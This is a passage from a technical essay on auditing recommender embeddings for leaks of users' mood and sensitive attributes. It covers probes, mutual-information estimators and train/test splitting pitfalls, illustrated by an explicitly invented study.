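| Chen and colleagues | NMF | films | age (3 groups) | 60.6 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
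| Chen and colleagues | NMF | music | country (8 groups) | 42.6 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Escobedo and colleagues | MultVAE | films | gender | 69.8 | 57.1 | 50 |
| Escobedo and colleagues | MultVAE | music | gender | 67.0 | 52.8 | 50 |
| Ganhör and colleagues | MultVAE | films | gender | 70.7 | 57.2 | 50 |
| Ganhör and colleagues | MultVAE | music | gender | 71.7 | 60.9 | 50 |

Ganhör, Escobedo and their colleagues removed the attributes with adversarial training, in which a second network learns to predict an attribute from the embedding while the recommender learns to make that prediction fail. Chen and colleagues changed the embeddings after training, until those of men and women, or of different age groups, had nearly the same distribution. Yu and colleagues also changed the embeddings after training, reducing an estimate of the mutual information between embedding and attribute while limiting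 how far the embeddings could move.

The adversarial results show why an audit needs a new probe. Ganhör and colleagues froze the trained recommender and trained a new network to predict gender from its embeddings. This network consistently predicted gender better than the adversary used during the recommender's training, so a service that relied on the adversary's score would have underestimated how much gender information remained.

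A score of 47.5% does not indicate more thorough removal than 50%, although Yu and colleagues count lower scores as better. A score consistently below chance on new users means the pattern the probe learned was reversed in the test group, which can be a side effect of how the removal treated the two groups. The scores of 33.3% and 12.5% are what a probe gets by giving everyone the same answer. Such a probe might still rank users slightly better than chance, which would show up in AUROC but not in balanced accuracy.

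Plain accuracy has the same weakness. After adversarial training, Resheff and colleagues tried linear probes, decision trees, random forests and boosted trees on vectors of ten numbers, and none was noticeably more accurate than always guessing "male", which scores 71.7%. With larger vectors, one setting gave 86.0%, well above the 77.8% from the recommender without adversarial training. Neighbouring settings gave 72.2% and 74.3%, so the 86.0% looks like an error.

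Some attributes leave little trace even before removal. Yu and colleagues also probed recommenders trained on data from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, which includes an anonymised user trait with several categories. Probing their NCF model gave 14.9% before removal and 14.4% after, both close to guessing. Chen and colleagues had found a modest leak, 21.8%, for the same trait with a similar model, so results can differ between teams even for a fixed attribute.

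Personal attributes can also show in what a recommender displays. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) reports using the lists of films recommended to users to predict gender correctly for up to 76.4% of them and age group for up to 46.5%. These predictions were about as accurate as those Resheff and colleagues made from a different recommender's embeddings, so keeping the embeddings secret would have done little to hide these attributes.

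The important difference between mood and attributes like gender or age is that mood labels are harder to collect. A user needs to report their gender or age only once, but has to answer another prompt for every mood report.

### The mood of a song

Recommender embeddings do contain a great deal of information about another kind of mood, the mood of songs. Korzeniowski and colleagues collected 66,993 songs with 188 different mood tags and tried to predict the tags from two types of embeddings. One type was computed from the audio, and the other was learned by matrix factorisation only from who had played which songs. The listening-based embeddings were clearly better overall, and the best audio model beat them on only 20 of the 188 tags.

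These embeddings represented songs, not listeners, but matrix factorisation also gives every listener a vector. It predicts more listening when the listener's vector and the song's vector point in similar directions, so someone who mostly plays gloomy songs tends to end up with a vector close to those of gloomy songs. A probe that can detect gloominess in song vectors may well detect it in listener vectors too.

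It detects a taste for gloomy songs, which is only indirect evidence that a person is gloomy. The tags came from editors who described whole albums, so a cheerful track on a bleak record counts as bleak. Researchers also distinguish the emotion that people perceive in a song from the emotion it induces in them. A listener can hear that a song is sad and feel comforted by it. *Are we there yet?* (2024), a survey of music datasets with emotion labels, shows that most of the recent ones it lists have labels for perceived emotion. One exception is SiTunes, whose 300 songs have labels for induced emotion.

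The mood an audit needs to measure may have been there before the song started, and may have been why the listener chose it. Even induced emotion is an imperfect measure of that mood, because it describes the song's effect on the listener. If the correlation between a song's mood and the listener's is 0.1, a probe that identified every song's mood perfectly, and used nothing else, would have an R² of 1% for the listener's mood and an AUROC of about 0.55.

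### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a probe on a recommender's embeddings to predict users' own mood reports, though several come close. *EEG-SVRec* (2024) describes a dataset in which 30 people wore a headset that recorded their brain activity during 3,657 viewings of recommended short videos, and rated how pleasant and how activated each video made them feel. Its benchmarks test whether the brain signals help a recommender predict ratings, not whether the recommender's embeddings reveal feelings. The feelings are also reactions to a video rather than the mood in which someone opened the app.

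Companies have trained models to predict their users' answers to survey questions, but the questions are about content, such as whether a video was entertaining, rather than the user's mood. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that one platform's predictions typically had a correlation of around 0.2 with the actual answers. If mood reports were predicted equally well, the AUROC would be about 0.59. Platforms build such models from features of the content, the user and the user's engagement, so results can be modest even with a company's own data.

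The main obstacle is probably that few people have both embeddings and mood reports. Companies hold the embeddings, while most of the mood reports come from academic studies. The 216 listening sessions in *Why Context Matters* include skips and changes in mood, but they would leave very little data for testing after training and tuning. The Bristol study by Jones and colleagues is more promising because it has thousands of mood records as well as Spotify histories.

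Researchers could use those histories without access to Spotify's embeddings. MultVAE computes a vector from a listening history, so it can represent people who were not in its training data. Researchers could train it on public listening records, freeze it, and feed it what each student had played in the hours before a mood report. They would have to drop any song missing from those records, and the results would apply to their own recommender, not Spotify's.

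## How many bits of mood does the representation carry?

The AUROC of 0.58 in the invented study measures how well one probe ranks the mood reports. Mutual information measures the dependence between the embedding and mood itself. It is zero if the two are independent and at most 0.88 bits when 30% of moods are low. It has to be estimated, and most estimators perform poorly when the true value is small.

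### What accuracy misses

Suppose the invented probe's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for the low reports and one for the others. An AUROC of 0.58 fixes the distance between the curves, in standard deviations:

d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(0.58) ≈ 0.29

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. When the curves are this close, the mutual information between score and label is approximately

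I ≈ π(1 − π)d² / (2 ln 2)

where π is the share of low reports. With π = 0.3 this gives about 0.012 bits, or 1.4% of the 0.88 bits of uncertainty.

Accuracy would not reveal this information. Under the same two curves, the chance of a low mood exceeds 50% for only about two of the 1,650 reports. To maximize accuracy, a probe should therefore label nearly every report "not low", and it will be right 70.0% of the time, the same as a rule that ignores the embedding.

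Converting accuracy into bits makes the problem worse. In *Information Leakage Detection through Approximate Bayes-optimal Prediction*, Gupta, Wever and Hüllermeier (2024) study how computer systems leak secrets, for example through the response times of encrypted servers. One of their methods takes a classifier's error rate and reports the midpoint between the lowest and highest mutual information compatible with it. If the best possible classifier is wrong 30% of the time on labels split 30 to 70, the information could be anything from 0 to 0.28 bits, so the method reports 0.14 bits. That is more than ten times the invented probe's figure, though the classifier may have learned nothing. Gupta and colleagues show this overestimate for a 30% minority class and abandon the method for unbalanced data.

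Bits can also rank two signals differently from AUROC. The midnight proxy has an AUROC of 0.56 and the embedding 0.58, yet each carries about 0.012 bits. Unlike AUROCs, bits add exactly, so the clock and the embedding together carry the clock's bits plus whatever the embedding adds once the clock is known.

### Label entropy minus log loss

The simplest estimator reuses the probe. For each held-out report, the auditor notes the probability q that the probe gave to the mood the volunteer reported, and takes −log₂ q. A probe that gives "low" a 40% chance pays 1.32 bits if the report is low and 0.74 bits if it is not. The average of these penalties is the log loss, or cross-entropy. A probe that always answers "30%" has an expected log loss of 0.88 bits, the entropy of the labels, and a probe that learns something from the embedding should pay less. The saving is related to the mutual information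 as follows:

H(M') − E[−log₂ q(M'|Z)] = I(Z;M') − E[KL(p‖q)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q) measures how far the probe's probabilities q are from the true ones p. It is never negative, so the expected saving is a lower bound on I(Z;M'). I(Z;M') measures information about the reported mood M', and errors in the reports usually make it smaller than the information about the actual mood M.

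Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023) point out in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that the variational bound on mutual information holds for any probe, from one linear layer to a large network. A larger probe can come closer to the true value if it has enough data. They recommend log loss over accuracy, which they prove is only loosely tied to mutual information.

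The bound holds only if the auditor scores the probe on people outside its training data. Logistic regression on a 120-number embedding has 120 weights to fit, and each training round in the invented study has 990 reports. By the standard large-sample approximation, fitting the weights without a penalty makes the estimate about 0.09 bits too high on the training reports and too low by the same amount on new ones. If the truth is 0.012 bits, the estimate would be roughly 0.10 bits on the training reports and −0.08 on new ones. A penalty on large weights reduces both errors.

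Sampling error also affects the label entropy, H(M'). The share of low reports varies by about 1.1 percentage points between samples of 1,650, which moves H(M') by 0.014 bits, more than the whole estimate. An auditor can avoid most of this error by scoring a constant prediction on the same held-out reports and subtracting the probe's loss from the constant's loss, since a chance excess of low reports affects both losses. This difference has a standard error of about 0.005 bits if the reports are independent, but the error is larger in practice because each volunteer sent 15 reports.

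Log loss also rises when a probe is overconfident, whereas AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the reports. A probe with an AUROC of 0.58 saves about zero bits if its probabilities are twice as far from 30% as they should be. The usual remedy is calibration, which fits a simple curve on separate data to turn the probe's scores into realistic probabilities.

Gupta and colleagues use calibration for this reason, but the log-loss formula in their paper averages the entropy of the classifier's own probabilities without using the true labels. The resulting estimate is not a lower bound on the information. For the overconfident probe, it would be about 0.05 bits, four times the true value, while the loss on the true labels gives zero. They report that calibration sometimes made one of their two tools overestimate the information in systems with no usable leak. An audit of mood should calculate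 the log loss from the true labels.

### Information that a stated family of probes can use

Since every probe gives its own lower bound, the result depends on which probes the auditor tried. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build this dependence into the definition. They start from a family V of models, each of which takes an embedding, or no input at all (∅), and returns a probability for each mood. The remaining uncertainty is the log loss of the best model in the family:

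H_V(M|Z) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[Z](M)]

H_V(M) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](M)]

Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(Z→M) = H_V(M) − H_V(M|Z)

If a model in the family V can give some probability after seeing an embedding, V must also contain a model that gives that same probability while ignoring the embedding. Logistic regression meets this condition because its weights can all be zero. The condition ensures that usable information is never negative.

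Usable information equals mutual information if V, the set of predictors the observer can use, contains every possible function. If V contains only linear predictions with normal errors of a fixed size, usable information equals R² times the variance of the outcome, up to a constant factor. The R² values from studies of music and phone use therefore also measure usable information for an observer limited to linear predictions.

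Unlike mutual information, usable information about mood can increase when a recommender processes its input. Suppose mood is low in 42% of late sessions with few skips and early sessions with many skips, and in 18% of sessions with the other two combinations, and that all four combinations are equally common. The hour and the number of skips together carry 0.05 bits about mood. Logistic regression on those two features can use none of it, because neither feature predicts mood on its own. If the recommender learns to represent the combination as a single number, logistic regression on that number can use all 0.05 bits. An embedding may therefore let simple models predict mood when they could not have done so from the log.

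Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate of usable information from N independent samples is close to the truth when the family of probes is simple enough, but their guarantee is too weak to help here. With 1,650 reports and probe probabilities between 10% and 90%, the guarantee allows an error of 0.44 bits at 95% confidence, before adding a term for the family's complexity. Reducing this to 0.012 bits would take more than two million reports.

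### Nearest neighbours

Other estimators, such as nearest-neighbour methods, are designed to estimate the full mutual information without being limited to a family of probes. Nearest-neighbour methods compare each report with those whose embeddings are closest to its own. For a low report, the auditor finds the distance to the third-nearest other low report and counts all the reports within that distance. If embedding and mood are independent, the three low reports should come with about seven others. If they come with only five, low reports make up 37.5% of the neighbourhood, compared with 30% overall. The estimate averages the logarithm of the local share divided by the overall share across all reports of both kinds, with a correction for small counts.

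The method needs each report to have neighbours close enough to resemble it. Splitting each of 120 dimensions in half produces about 10³⁶ cells, and the invented study has only 1,650 reports. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) note in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* that traditional estimators often fail beyond about ten dimensions in total.

### Neural critics

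Neural estimators train a network, the critic, to tell real pairs from shuffled ones. The critic T receives an embedding and a mood label and returns a number, which should be high if the two belong to the same report. MINE, the mutual information neural estimator, adjusts the critic to maximise

E_real[T(Z,M')] − ln E_shuffled[e^T(Z,M')]

The result is in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. For any fixed critic, the exact value of this expression is a lower bound on the mutual information. The second term is hard to estimate from a sample because a few rare pairs with a very high T can dominate the average of an exponential. If the sample doesn't include those pairs, the term comes out too small and the estimate too large.

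A "lower bound" on mutual information can be more than twice the true value when it is computed from a finite sample. *Information Estimation with Discrete Diffusion* (2026) reports a test on synthetic data with a true mutual information of 0.5. MINE returned 1.10, the related estimator NWJ returned 1.18, and SMILE, which limits extreme critic values to reduce variance, returned 1.60. MINDE, which uses diffusion models of the kind that generate images, returned 0.25.

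InfoNCE turns the task into a multiple-choice test. The critic sees one embedding and a batch of N labels and has to pick the label that belongs to it:

I_InfoNCE = average of ln [ e^T(zᵢ,mᵢ) / ((1/N) Σⱼ e^T(zᵢ,mⱼ)) ]

This estimate varies less but cannot exceed log₂ N bits, where N is the batch size. For batches of 128 the limit is 7 bits, which is enough for a binary mood because it carries at most 1 bit.

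Critics are most useful when both variables are complicated, such as two photographs of the same object, because nobody knows the entropy of either. With two possible moods, the label entropy is easy to estimate, so a critic adds little. Choi and colleagues show that training a simple critic with InfoNCE amounts to training an ordinary linear probe with log loss. In tests with class labels, Gupta and colleagues found that MINE generalised worst of the methods they compared.

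### An upper bound, under conditions

An auditor who wants to show that little mood information remains would prefer an upper bound. An engineer training a recommender to contain less of it would too, because minimising a lower bound may only make the bound looser. Research on fair recommenders often has the engineer's aim, but for sensitive attributes. *Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs* (2025), for example, splits each user embedding into a part that keeps sensitive attributes and a part meant to exclude them, and minimises the mutual information between the two. *Adaptive Fair Representation Learning for Personalized Fairness in Recommendations via Information Alignment* (2024) has similar goals and describes mutual information as difficult to evaluate.

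Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020) proposed an upper bound in *CLUB*, short for contrastive log-ratio upper bound. It compares the probability of the true label with the probability of a label drawn from a random other report:

I_CLUB = E_real[log₂ p(M'|Z)] − E_shuffled[log₂ p(M'|Z)]

If p is the true conditional probability, this quantity is never below the mutual information. When the dependence is weak, it is about twice the mutual information, so it would be about 0.025 bits for the invented embedding.

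The true p is unknown, so in practice a probe's q replaces it. Cheng and colleagues prove that the result is still an upper bound if q fits the real pairs at least as well as the shuffled ones, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. A probe that has learned nothing doesn't meet this condition when the representation carries mood information. It gives every report the same 30%, so the two averages are equal and CLUB returns zero, even though the true value is positive.

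CLUB stops being an upper bound well before that point. Suppose a weight penalty pulls the probe's predictions toward 30%, so that they differ from it by only a fraction of the correct amount. For weak signals, CLUB falls below the true mutual information when that fraction is less than a half, and small studies need strong penalties. Cheng and colleagues also show that when the condition fails, the error is smaller than the divergence between p and q. An auditor cannot measure that divergence, because the log loss combines it with the true remaining entropy. CLUB may serve as a training signal, but a low value cannot show that an embedding carries little mood information, and no estimator can give an upper bound from samples without further assumptions.

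### The limit that hardly matters here

The best-known negative result in this field concerns lower bounds. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any procedure that turns N samples into a number and that, whatever the distribution, stays at or below the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. They prove that for N of at least 50, with probability at least 0.96, the number it returns is no greater than

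2 ln N + 5 nats

The proof resembles the birthday paradox. If an outcome is rare enough, it will probably not occur twice among N samples, so the samples look the same whether the rare outcomes number a few times N² or vastly more. A procedure that is safe for every distribution has to allow for the smaller number, and a variable with that many outcomes has an entropy of only about 2 ln N. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019) give a closely related result in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, which says that a tight lower bound needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the information.

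With 1,650 reports, the theorem's limit is 19.8 nats, or 28.6 bits. A binary mood label that is low in 30% of cases carries at most 0.88 bits, so the limit doesn't rule out any value an auditor might want to report. It would matter when measuring how much an embedding reveals about a whole listening history, which could be hundreds of bits.

McAllester and Stratos also found an error in a theorem stating that MINE gives accurate estimates from moderately sized samples. They suggest instead training a model to estimate each of two entropies by its log loss, then subtracting the second from the first. In general, the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on mutual information, because both estimates may be too high. With mood labels, only the second entropy, that of mood given the representation, needs a trained model, and the difference is again how much the probe reduces log loss.

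### Weak signals in small samples

A mood audit is difficult because it measures small amounts of information, and an estimate's bias and random error can exceed the amount itself. Recent tests of estimators include some encouraging results for small samples, but hardly any for such small amounts of information.

Abdelaleem and colleagues estimated the dependence between two sets of 500 numbers from 256 samples and came close to the true value of 4 bits. They succeeded because ten hidden variables produced all the dependence. When they spread the same 4 bits over 500 hidden variables, about 0.008 bits each, even 100,000 samples were not enough. By their analysis, the number of samples needed grows with the square of the number of hidden variables and is inversely proportional to the total information. A single weak mood signal is therefore easier to find than 500 of them, but it carries far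 less than 4 bits, which increases the number of samples needed.

Their protocol also checks whether an estimate depends on the amount of data. The analyst computes it on the full data, on each half, on each third and so on down to tenths, then extends the trend to an infinitely large sample. If the trend is curved, the analyst reports a failure. In the invented study, a tenth of the data would be 11 volunteers with 165 reports, too few to train a probe on 120 numbers. The analyst also stops training when the held-out estimate peaks, but reports the value on the training data. This corrects a downward bias in their experiments, but the value is no longer a lower bound, so a positive result is less convincing.

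The weakest dependence among the highlighted results has a true value of 0.26 bits. The protocol estimated it correctly from 10,000 samples, with an uncertainty of 0.04 bits. That uncertainty is more than three times the 0.012 bits in the invented study.

Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) compared seven estimators in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* and found that none was best in every setting. Nearest-neighbour methods did best with few dimensions, low information and small samples. Neural critics did better with many dimensions, and Foresti and colleagues conclude that they stay accurate with as few as 500 samples if the information is low. Their supporting table shows average errors of 1.5 to 1.9 nats at 500 samples, but these are averaged over true values as high as 10 nats. A binary mood with 30% low cases can carry at most 0.61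 nats, so the table gives little evidence about errors at the near-zero values relevant to mood.

Their tests on embeddings of small photographs are more relevant. In these tests, the shared information was the class of object. With 512-number embeddings, the critics were off by 0.03 to 0.05 nats when the true value was 0.5 nats, and by less than 0.01 when it was zero. The same methods failed completely on the uncompressed photographs, so Foresti and colleagues recommend compressing the data first, even for neural estimators.

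An estimator can be correct when the true value is zero and still fail to detect dependence. With 16-number embeddings, the error of the neighbour-based method WKL equalled the true value at 0, 0.5 and 2.3, so it seems to have returned zero every time. An auditor should therefore add artificial dependence of known strength to the data and check that the estimator detects it. *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?* (2026) describes such a check for a study of protein models. The critic gave low scores where there was no dependence and higher scores to stronger dependence, but it substantially underestimated moderate and strong values. The study therefore uses the scores only for comparison, not as amounts of information.

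These results suggest that an auditor can estimate the mutual information between the mood label and a probe's score, which is a single number, instead of working with all 120 dimensions of the embedding. If the probe was trained on other people, its score cannot carry more mood information than the embedding, by the data-processing inequality. The true mutual information between score and label is therefore a lower bound for the embedding. The estimate is still biased upward. Sorting 1,650 scores into ten bins and computing the information from the counts gives about 0.004 bits on average when the scores are pure noise, a third of the invented study's figure.

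Swapping whole sets of 15 labels between volunteers, as for the AUROC, shows how large this bias is for any estimator. The software library *infomeasure-rs* (2026) and *Cross Mutual Information* (2025) use similar block-wise shuffling when successive observations resemble each other. The spread of the shuffled estimates shows what the estimator returns when the labels are unrelated to the representation. It is not a confidence interval for the real estimate, as the description of *infomeasure-rs* notes.

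### From R² to bits

Studies that treat mood as a continuous scale usually report R². If mood and prediction are jointly normal, R² determines the mutual information:

I = −½ log₂(1 − R²)

An R² of 0.02 corresponds to 0.015 bits and an R² of 0.06 to 0.045 bits. The formula still gives a lower bound even when only the mood ratings are normally distributed, because normally distributed errors have the highest entropy for a given variance.

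These bits measure information about the whole valence scale, and some of that information is lost when moods are divided only into "low" and "not low". The table assumes joint normality and counts the lowest 30% of moods as low.

| R² | AUROC | Bits about valence | Bits about low or not low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| about 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.022 | 0.012 |
| 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.045 | 0.025 |

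Reducing the mood scale to two categories loses a little over 40% of the information, so an auditor with detailed ratings should also estimate the information about the full scale, especially when there are few reports.

The bottom row matches the average R² that Langener and colleagues found with richer data than a music service has. A music service that finds much more than 0.025 bits about low mood in its embeddings should first look for a mistake, such as the same volunteers appearing in both training and test data.

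### A small average can hide a concentrated leak

A service could exploit low moods even if the representation carried only 0.012 bits of information about mood, because mutual information is an average over all sessions and the service could act only on those with the highest scores. Under the two bell curves from the start of this section, about 48% of the reports in the top 1% of scores are low, compared with 30% overall. Among a million sessions, the top 1% would contain about 4,800 low-mood sessions, compared with about 3,000 in a random 1%.

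The 48% figure comes from the assumed shape of the curves, and the invented study could not confirm it directly. The top 1% of its reports is about 16, of which about eight should be low. Even if the scores were meaningless, eight or more of those 16 would be low about 7% of the time.

A leak of about 0.012 bits can also be concentrated in a few sessions. An embedding might reveal nothing about 99.3% of sessions but mark the other 0.7% with a pattern that occurs only when people feel low. Its AUROC would be only 0.51, because most pairs of reports would be tied, and many auditors would dismiss that as noise. Yet among a million sessions, the service could identify 7,000 in which the person felt low, without error. In the invented study, about 12 reports would show the pattern, and a probe with a strong weight penalty could easily miss it.

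## How should a test on held-out mood reports be designed?

What a probe's score measures depends on how the auditor divides the mood reports. The invented probe's AUROC of 0.58 comes from volunteers whose reports were not used to train it. If the auditor had instead held out a random fifth of the reports, the same procedure could have produced a much higher score, because the probe would have trained on other reports from the same people.

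### Random reports, later reports and new people

A random split assigns each report to the training or test set by chance, so almost every volunteer has reports in both. A chronological split trains the probe on each person's earlier reports and tests it on their later ones. A split by person, which the invented service used, tests the probe only on people whose reports were not in the training set.

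Holding out individual reports instead of whole people can turn a null result into a strong one. *Generalization and Personalization of Mobile Sensing-Based Mood Inference Models* (Meegahapola, Droz et al., 2022) describes a study of 678 students in eight countries, who provided nearly 330,000 mood reports along with phone data such as movement, wifi signal and app use. The study's random forests had an average AUROC of 0.51 for detecting negative moods in new people from the same country. When the researchers moved half of each test person's reports, chosen without regard to time, into the training data and removed an equal number of other reports, the average rose to 0.85.

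Meegahapola and colleagues see this as the benefit of personalisation. That may explain some of it, but a model can also recognise someone's phone by its usual wifi signal and apps, then predict the mood its owner usually reports. The students averaged nearly 490 reports each, so most test reports probably also had a training report close to them in time, with similar mood and phone data.

In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) measured how well a model can score just by recognizing people. They used voice recordings from 22 people, half of whom had Parkinson's disease, and shuffled the diagnoses between people while giving all of one person's recordings the same label, so a model could learn nothing about the disease. With a random split of the recordings, the AUROC was still around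 0.95. It fell as the researchers added more people, because a larger group is harder to tell apart. They recommend splitting by person, and cite a review in which 28 of 62 studies with repeated measurements had used a random split.

A random split can inflate a score even when all the data come from one person and the model can't gain by telling people apart. *Monitoring and Prediction of Mood in Elderly People during Daily Life Activities* (2026) trained a separate model for each participant and reports 90% accuracy for the best participant when a random quarter of the data was held out. Accuracy was below 40% when the researchers held out whole days. Reports from the same day share their circumstances, so training on a morning report makes that afternoon's report easier to predict.

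*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* argues that splitting by person is not always a valid substitute for a random split, because the theory behind cross-validation assumes that the way of dividing the data does not depend on the data. Splitting by person also tests only on new users, while a recommender mostly serves existing ones, so the test could miss signs of low mood that are specific to one listener. A chronological split can detect these signs without putting reports from the same afternoon in both the training and test sets.

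*EmoPhone* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of test, on 53,139 reports from 282 Korean students. Models used phone and wristband data from before each prompt to predict the students' self-reported valence, arousal, stress and how much the prompt disturbed them. Averaged over these four measures, the best models had an AUROC of 0.598 on later reports from known people, 0.568 on new people and 0.542 on students from a different year of the study.

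The gap in scores between known and new people is far smaller here than in the eight-country study, partly because Zhang and colleagues labelled reports differently in their two tests. In the chronological test, they labelled each report high or low relative to that student's own median, so recognising a student helped little. In the test on new people, they used one median for everyone. The chronological score of 0.598 therefore mostly reflects how well the model predicted when students felt worse than usual, while the score of 0.568 on new people also depends on how well it predicted which students tend to feel worse.

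### One probe, three results

Suppose that the invented music service also probes its user embeddings, which it recomputes daily, and that a fifth of the variance in mood comes from stable differences between people. The table gives invented AUROCs for this probe under each split. The third column gives the AUROC the auditor would get without any embedding, by guessing that people feel as they did in their training reports. The last column gives the AUROC when low reports are compared only with other reports from the same person.

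| Held-out reports | Probe | Guessing each person's usual mood | Probe, same-person pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random reports | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Later reports from known people | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| New people | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the held-out reports are chosen at random, the probe can identify most volunteers from their embeddings and predict their usual mood. It also benefits from training on reports sent on the same or neighbouring days, whose embeddings are nearly identical. When the held-out reports are later ones, the embeddings have drifted, so the probe identifies fewer people and does worse than the simple guess. When they come from new people, the probe is useless because it never learned how low mood shows up in an embedding. An auditor who published only the first row would wrongly report that the embeddings leak mood.

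### The personal baseline

In *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017) call the guess in the third column the personal baseline. They reviewed studies that used sensor data, mostly from phones and wearables, to predict people's repeated reports of mood or stress. About 77% of the studies omitted this baseline. Many of those used a population baseline, which is the same guess for everyone, and others reported no baseline.

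The omission matters because people's average moods can differ a lot. For some mood measures, always predicting each person's average explains over 80% of the variance across the population. A model could therefore reach an R² of 0.8 without any information about when a person feels better or worse.

DeMasi and colleagues demonstrated the problem on two public datasets, with 15 students in one and 31 members of a university community in the other. They predicted daily stress and happiness from phone location data, using features such as time at home and the number of places visited. Models trained on one person's data did much better than the population baseline. To find out whether they had learned anything useful, the researchers calculated what they call user lift for each person:

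user lift = error of the personal baseline − error of the model

They then tested whether the average lift was above zero. It was not significantly above zero in any of six comparisons. The best result was for stress in the larger dataset, where the baseline was wrong on 25.2% of days and the model on 23.4%. For happiness, the model was wrong on 18.7% of days and the baseline on 16.5%. All three models that predicted a level of stress or happiness, rather than a yes or no, did slightly worse than the personal average.

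The figure of 80% will not apply to every kind of report. DeMasi and colleagues averaged each person's answers over a day, which smooths out hourly changes and raises the share of variance that comes from stable differences between people. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) reports that differences between people accounted for only about 20% of the variance in regret after individual social media sessions. Mood reports from single moments, like those in the invented study, may be closer to 20%.

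User lift can also be computed with the metrics used for probes. The personal baseline gives all of one person's reports the same score, so its AUROC on pairs of reports from the same person is always 0.5, and lift is the amount by which the probe's AUROC exceeds that. With log loss, user lift amounts to conditional probing with the person's usual mood as the baseline.

### MoodScope and its replication

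*MoodScope* (LiKamWa, Liu and colleagues, 2013), the best-known success in predicting mood from phones, shows how much results depend on these choices. The study followed 32 iPhone users in China and the United States for two months and predicted each person's average mood for the day from calls, messages, emails, apps, web visits and location. Models trained on one person's data were within half a point on a five-point scale for 93% of days. A model trained on everyone else's data was that close on 66% of days, fewer than the 73% achieved by guessing each person's own average.

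Unlike most of the studies that DeMasi and colleagues reviewed, the study by LiKamWa and colleagues reported a personal baseline, and its personal models reduced the average squared error by 69% compared with that baseline. But LiKamWa and colleagues had 128 features and only 60 days per person. They added features one at a time, keeping about 16 on average, and stopped when another would have increased the error. Adding a feature can never increase the error of a least-squares regression on its own training data, so they appear to have chosen the features by their error on the same held-out days they used for the final score. By a rough calculation, choosing 16 of 128 columns of random numbers in this way would produce most of the 69% reduction.

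Asselbergs, Ruwaard and colleagues (2016), in *Mobile Phone-Based Unobtrusive Ecological Momentary Assessment of Day-to-Day Mood*, tried to replicate the result with 27 Dutch students over six weeks. They also added features one at a time, but stopped at eight at most. They describe scoring each day with a model trained on all the other days. Their personal models were right on 55% to 76% of days, depending on the mood measure and how features were chosen. The models did significantly worse than two naive benchmarks, one that always guessed the student's average mood and one that used the student's moods from the previous two days. For valence, the models were right on 76% of days, while guessing the average was right on 85%.

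The replication by Asselbergs and colleagues had fewer days of data per person than the original study, lacked email, web and location data, and excluded applicants with severe depressive symptoms. They doubt that the missing data would have changed the main finding, because the method fits chance patterns too readily. They also ran a stricter test that trained only on earlier days, using the first seven to predict the eighth, the first eight to predict the ninth, and so on. In this test too, the personal models generally did worse than the average.

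More recent work has found a small improvement over the baseline. *TrustmeWatcher* (2026) describes a workplace app that predicts answers to well-being questions from people's activity. On later answers from people whose earlier answers were available, the mean squared error was 1.3 for guessing the overall average, 0.85 for guessing each person's average and 0.78 for the model. The model's R² is therefore 40% relative to the overall average and 8% relative to each person's average.

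In *Modeling Short-Term Symptom Changes and Behavioral Subtypes of Depression and Anxiety*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) predicted whether symptom scores rose, fell or stayed the same over two weeks. Clinicians rated 95 South Korean adults at the start and end of that period. Models given phone data, age, sex and the first score had an AUROC of 0.72 for both depression and anxiety. Without the first score, the AUROC fell to 0.57 for depression and 0.59 for anxiety. Kim and colleagues conclude that phone data may provide modest supplementary information.

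That conclusion is reasonable, but their comparison measures what the first score adds to the phone data. Measuring what the phone data add to the first score would require a third model with the first score, age and sex but no phone data. The first score is also bound to predict change to some extent, because most participants had few symptoms and someone who starts at zero cannot improve.

### When the usual mood is itself a leak

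DeMasi and colleagues call an algorithm that only predicts a person's usual mood "entirely useless". That is right for clinical monitoring, because a doctor who has treated someone for months already knows how that person usually feels and wants to hear about changes.

A recommender whose mood inputs have been removed is different because it is not supposed to have information about anyone's usual mood either. If its embeddings reveal which listeners tend to feel low, the service can treat those listeners differently every day without detecting a particular bad day. An audit that reported only user lift would subtract this information along with the baseline, so the system could pass while still holding it.

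Evidence that embeddings leak people's usual mood should come from people whose reports were not used to train the probe. Under a random split, the probe learns each volunteer's usual mood from their own reports in the training data and uses the embedding only to identify the volunteer, which a customer number would do equally well. If the probe identifies a habitually gloomy person whose reports were not in its training data, the information must have come from the embedding.

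Recognition matters in its own right only when a service that has removed its mood selector still has records of what each listener selected. The service could train a model on those records and use the embeddings to match them to current users. The remedy is to delete the records, because any identifier would allow the same match.

The auditor should report two scores for new people. The between-person score is the share of volunteer pairs in which the person with the higher average probe score also reported low moods more often. For the within-person score, the auditor compares low-mood reports only with other reports from the same volunteer. The ordinary AUROC mixes the two kinds of comparison, and in the invented study, fewer than 1% of its pairs consist of two reports from one person.

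The session embedding's overall score of 0.58 could come entirely from differences between people, in which case its within-person score will be 0.50. It could also come from a within-person score of about 0.59, if a fifth of the variance in mood is between people and the probe detects none of it. In that second case, the service could time an offer for a person's bad evening but could not identify the people who have many bad evenings.

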